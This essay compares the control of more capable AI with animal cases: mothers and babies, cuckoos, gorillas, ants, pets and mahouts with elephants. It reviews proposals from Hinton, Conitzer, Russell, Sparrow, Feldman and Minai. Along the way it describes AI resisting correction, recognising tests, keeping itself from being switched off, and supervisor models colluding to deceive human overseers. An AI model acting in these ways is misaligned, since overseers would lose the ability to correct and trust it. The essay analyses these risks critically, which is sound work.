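In October 2026 Hinton and fellow AI researcher Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in a letter calling for a global organisation to write rules for containing AI models that can hack and to record containment failures (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Zoos improved their ape enclosures by sharing reports of escapes, but they could learn this way because most escapes did little harm. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton said of AI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, says that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong and that his estimate of the risk has no scientific basis. But Huang also says that AI laboratories shouldn't release systems they don't control.

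### Babies, pets, cuckoos and parasites

Hinton told GZERO Media (2025) that smarter things are generally in charge of dumber things. There are exceptions, at least if being in charge means getting the other party to do what you need.

A newborn baby can't plan, yet it gets adults to feed it at three in the morning. It cries, and most parents find crying hard to ignore. Both the crying and the parents' response evolved, because parents who responded had more surviving children. The baby's influence is narrow. It can wake its mother, but it can't stop her from having it vaccinated, and she decides almost everything else about its life. She mostly does what she already wants, which is to keep the baby well, so she is more like a cat that sleeps on the sofa because it likes the sofa than an agent under the baby's control.

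Cats can influence their owners through sound. In 2009 Karen McComb and colleagues found that some cats, when they want food, add a high-pitched sound like a baby's cry to their purr, and that people hear these purrs as more urgent. A cat may learn to do this more with an owner who responds, but it relies on a sensitivity people already had. Dogs' influence also comes partly from people, who bred the dogs they found appealing. A cat's owner still decides whether to have it neutered and when to have it put down.

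A cuckoo chick gets its hosts to act against their own interests. It hatches in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and pushes out the eggs. The hosts then feed it until it is several times their size. Nick Davies and colleagues reported in 1998 that its rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood. When they put a single blackbird chick in a reed warbler's nest, the hosts brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo, but they brought it as much when a loudspeaker beside the nest played cuckoo calls. The call works because reed warblers already respond to the sound of hungry chicks. Hosts do evolve defences, such as throwing out eggs that look wrong, but this takes many generations, while an agent that could reason about what was in its nest might detect the cuckoo in a few minutes.

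Parasites can change a host's behavior without relying on anything the host wants. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, reproduces sexually only in cats. In 2000 Manuel Berdoy and colleagues found that infected rats lost some of their aversion to the smell of cats, which probably makes them easier to catch. The parasite doesn't plan this; it descends from parasites whose effects on rats happened to get them into cats. Developers can also alter an AI system directly, by changing its weights, but unlike the parasite they can choose what to aim for.

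These cases show that an agent with almost no understanding can steer one with much more. But each method evolved through an enormous number of failures, which killed individual chicks and parasites without wiping out their species. People may not get many attempts with a system that plans better than they do. But unlike a cuckoo, they can deliberately shape the agent's dispositions before it becomes more capable than they are.

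Kostroma's moose farm comes closest to using this kind of influence deliberately. The milkmaid takes the newborn calf's place, and the cow adopts her and returns to be milked. A weaker party can therefore use maternal instinct to manage a much stronger animal. But the milkmaid didn't create the instinct, and she plans far better than the cow, which never finds out what happened to the calf.

### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

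At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton argued that companies were wrong to try to keep AI submissive, because a much smarter system would find ways around any restraint. He proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI instead. He said that a mother and her baby are our one example of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing". In his analogy, AI would be the mother and people would be the baby (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

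Hinton thinks current AI doesn't have such an instinct. He said in September 2026 that its main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give it, and that it may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He also admits that he doesn't know how to build the instinct.

The proposal is attractive because restraints become less reliable as the planning gap grows, but being cleverer than her baby doesn't seem to weaken a mother's care for it. If she wants the baby to be well, her intelligence helps her care for it. The proposal is therefore an attempt at alignment rather than control, despite Hinton's wording.

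An AI system able to rewrite itself might remove its maternal instinct. Hinton's answer in 2025 was that most caring AI mothers wouldn't want to, because they wouldn't want us to die. This is reasonable up to a point, since an agent will judge a change to its goals by the goals it has now. But if developers mistakenly produce a system that cares about something slightly different, such as keeping people calm, it will have just as much reason to resist correction. By October 2026 Hinton was asking whether a protective disposition would last in a system that could modify its own code, as EconoTimes reports in *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

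The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. TechCentral.ie, which reports his criticism, adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, and that the simulation would guarantee nothing once incentives change. But people's safety depends more on whether the system keeps protecting them when doing so conflicts with its other goals than on whether it feels anything. Developers would have to test for this, and a capable model may recognise the tests.

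Maternal care is also less dependable than the proposal suggests. TechCentral.ie reports that critics regard maternal instinct as partly a myth. On the early Canadian fox farms, females often ate their young, and human parents have sometimes abandoned or killed babies they couldn't support. Most mothers care for their babies, but a few AI systems that didn't care for people could eventually outnumber the rest if they copied themselves faster.

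Other critics dislike the goal itself. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the problem and that people should never give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI. Li's objection has some force even if the instinct works perfectly. A good mother gradually hands over decisions as her child grows up, but people wouldn't catch up with an AI system that kept improving.

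### Humans working for ants

If AI becomes much more intelligent than us, we may not know what to ask it for. Hinton similarly says that machines may understand things our brains can't, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this problem by imagining that ants have somehow succeeded in aligning humans with the ants' interests, and he asks whether the ants should be pleased with the result. The humans in the paper write seven short memoirs, each under a different arrangement.

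| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Disease destroys colonies, and the humans have never studied disease |
| Whatever maximises their satisfaction from killing anteaters near colonies | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| The same tasks as before, but they may study in their free time | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
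| Only give information | They can point out food and predators but can't explain infection |
| Act on what they know, but only in ways ants recognise | They turn infected ants away but may not use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants, who stay on Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council of humans argues about it and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

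Most of these correspond to real proposals for AI, such as building systems that only answer questions or that infer people's preferences from their behaviour. The ants lose most of the help the humans could give if the ants' own concepts limit what the humans may do. With looser limits, the humans make the important decisions, and it is hard to say in what sense the ants still direct them.

Ants could perhaps judge some results without understanding the methods, as a patient can tell that a drug is working. A colony that counted its dead would notice an increase in anteater attacks, but only after they had happened, and it couldn't trace them to a farm it had no concept of. It also couldn't tell the human farmers from human protectors, because both kill anteaters.

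Conitzer doesn't conclude that alignment research is useless. He suspects that many researchers implicitly assume a smaller gap. They may expect AI to end up only somewhat ahead of the best human experts, so that people with enough time and help could still follow its reasoning. Or they may worry about AI that is far ahead in some abilities, such as speed or engineering, and behind in others. He finds the second possibility more realistic. People also have language, which ants lack, so they can ask a system to explain itself and learn from the answer. This makes the ant comparison too pessimistic for moderate gaps. Conitzer replies that we can't be confident that a human brain can understand everything important, however good the explanation.

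### Gorillas and pets

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humans living with more intelligent machines to gorillas living with humans. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to humans too, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans decide. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

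People have mostly harmed gorillas without hating them, by clearing forest and hunting for meat. Mountain gorillas have recovered to a little over 1,000 because some people want them to survive and tourists pay to see them. The gorillas did nothing to bring this about. Minai similarly argues that we may be no more able to constrain the attitudes of a much more intelligent AI than chimpanzees are to constrain ours.

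The comparison between gorillas and humans shows how badly the weaker party can fare when it has no control over the stronger one. But it is poor evidence that people will fare as badly with more capable agents, because gorillas had none of a keeper's advantages. They didn't train the first humans, test them or decide how many there should be.

Pets with kind owners do better than gorillas. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that this would be a disaster however well the computers treated us. The argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take the other's interests into account. Whether it actually interferes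 makes no difference, so a dog allowed to roam the house is still dominated, because its owner could confine it at any time.

Sparrow considers an AI system that asks people what they want and then carries it out. He argues that power is compatible with freedom only if those subject to it can restrain it when they aren't convinced, as citizens can by overthrowing a government as a last resort. Even a guarantee that the system will never want to harm people doesn't satisfy him, because it would still be able to harm them if it wanted to. A system designed to be incapable of wanting to harm people might pass, but he doubts that anyone could build one. Making a system's motives permanent would also preserve any mistakes in them.

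This argument is about freedom, so someone who cares only about safety can accept it and still want friendly AI. It also assumes that people couldn't stop a superintelligent system, which Sparrow calls "an article of faith" among writers on the subject. If people could reliably cut off its electricity, they would have a check on its power over them, and by Pettit's standard it might not dominate them. The keeper's remaining advantages therefore matter for freedom as well as for safety.

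### AI operators and bounded alignment

Some writers think that people could supervise AI much as handlers supervise working animals. Feldman and colleagues propose that armies train "AI operators", modelled on mahouts, to look after AI weapons while soldiers direct the fighting. The operators would watch displays of what was happening inside each AI model. If a model behaved oddly, they would switch it off or replace it with one that had a different design or training data. Having different models matters because an enemy who learns to fool one model can fool every weapon that uses it.

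An enemy can also jam communications. For this case Feldman and colleagues propose "mechanical mahouts", AI systems that learn by shadowing the human operators and take over when contact is lost. If the weapon's AI behaves suspiciously or goes unsupervised for too long, simple rule-based software takes over and can withdraw the weapon. They also warn that an enemy could turn such weapons against their own side. They compare this with a campaign in 1023 in which saboteurs drugged an army's elephants, which then rampaged through the camp. The commander ordered the animals killed, but the mahouts led them into the forest to recover.

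The proposal assumes that AI is faster and more precise than people, and that people are more creative and better at adapting to new situations. A mahout has the same kind of advantage over an elephant. That assumption was reasonable in 2024, but models have since derived new mathematical results. If the AI were also better at handling the unexpected, the operators would contribute only their authority to switch it off.

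Minai expects less of control. He defines bounded alignment as behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily the best possible. He thinks we shouldn't expect more from AI than from well-behaved people and trained animals. He argues that the qualities that make an agent safe, such as obedience and transparency, trade off against those that make it useful, such as autonomy and creativity. Even a robot waiter would have to improvise in unforeseen situations, and the ability to improvise would also allow it to disobey.

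Behaving acceptably "almost always" may not be enough when there are very many agents. If a billion agents each made 100 decisions a day and only one decision in a million was unacceptable, they would make 100,000 unacceptable decisions every day. People could tolerate that if each were about as serious as a dog bite, but not if a few were irreversible.

To reach bounded alignment, Minai would give AI a structure and drives more like an animal's, so that people and AI could predict each other. He would also teach it values in stages from the beginning, as owners house-train a puppy, instead of correcting a model that is already highly capable. This addresses how little people and AI know about each other. But Minai lists self-preservation among the basic drives of animals and says it gives rise to others, including the drive to dominate. Copying animals closely enough to make AI predictable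 might also make it harder to switch off. Bounded alignment also seems to assume an agent whose planning ability is fairly close to ours, since Minai concedes that people may be unable to constrain one that is much more intelligent.

People could also use AI to supervise other AI, as mahouts use trained elephants called kumkis to hold elephants that no person could hold. This is probably the most promising way to deal with a large gap in ability, because the supervisor can read as fast as the other system writes and doesn't get tired. But mahouts need kumkis only for their strength and still do the planning themselves. People would rely on an AI supervisor for understanding, so they would have to trust its judgement about plans they couldn't follow.

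Kumkis also work because elephants don't get much stronger from one generation to the next. A calf will become about as strong as the elephants that hold it now, so its mahout can later use it to tame another calf. But each new AI model may be more capable than the one supervising it. If every model had a 95% chance of keeping its successor under control, the chance that all of them would succeed would be 77% over five generations and 60% over ten.

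Using several supervisors helps only if they make different mistakes. Two that each miss 10% of dangerous plans will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they are copies of one model. If a supervisor and the system it watches both plan better than people, they might also agree on a plan to deceive their human overseers, which a kumki (a trained elephant used to handle other elephants) and a calf can't do to their mahout.
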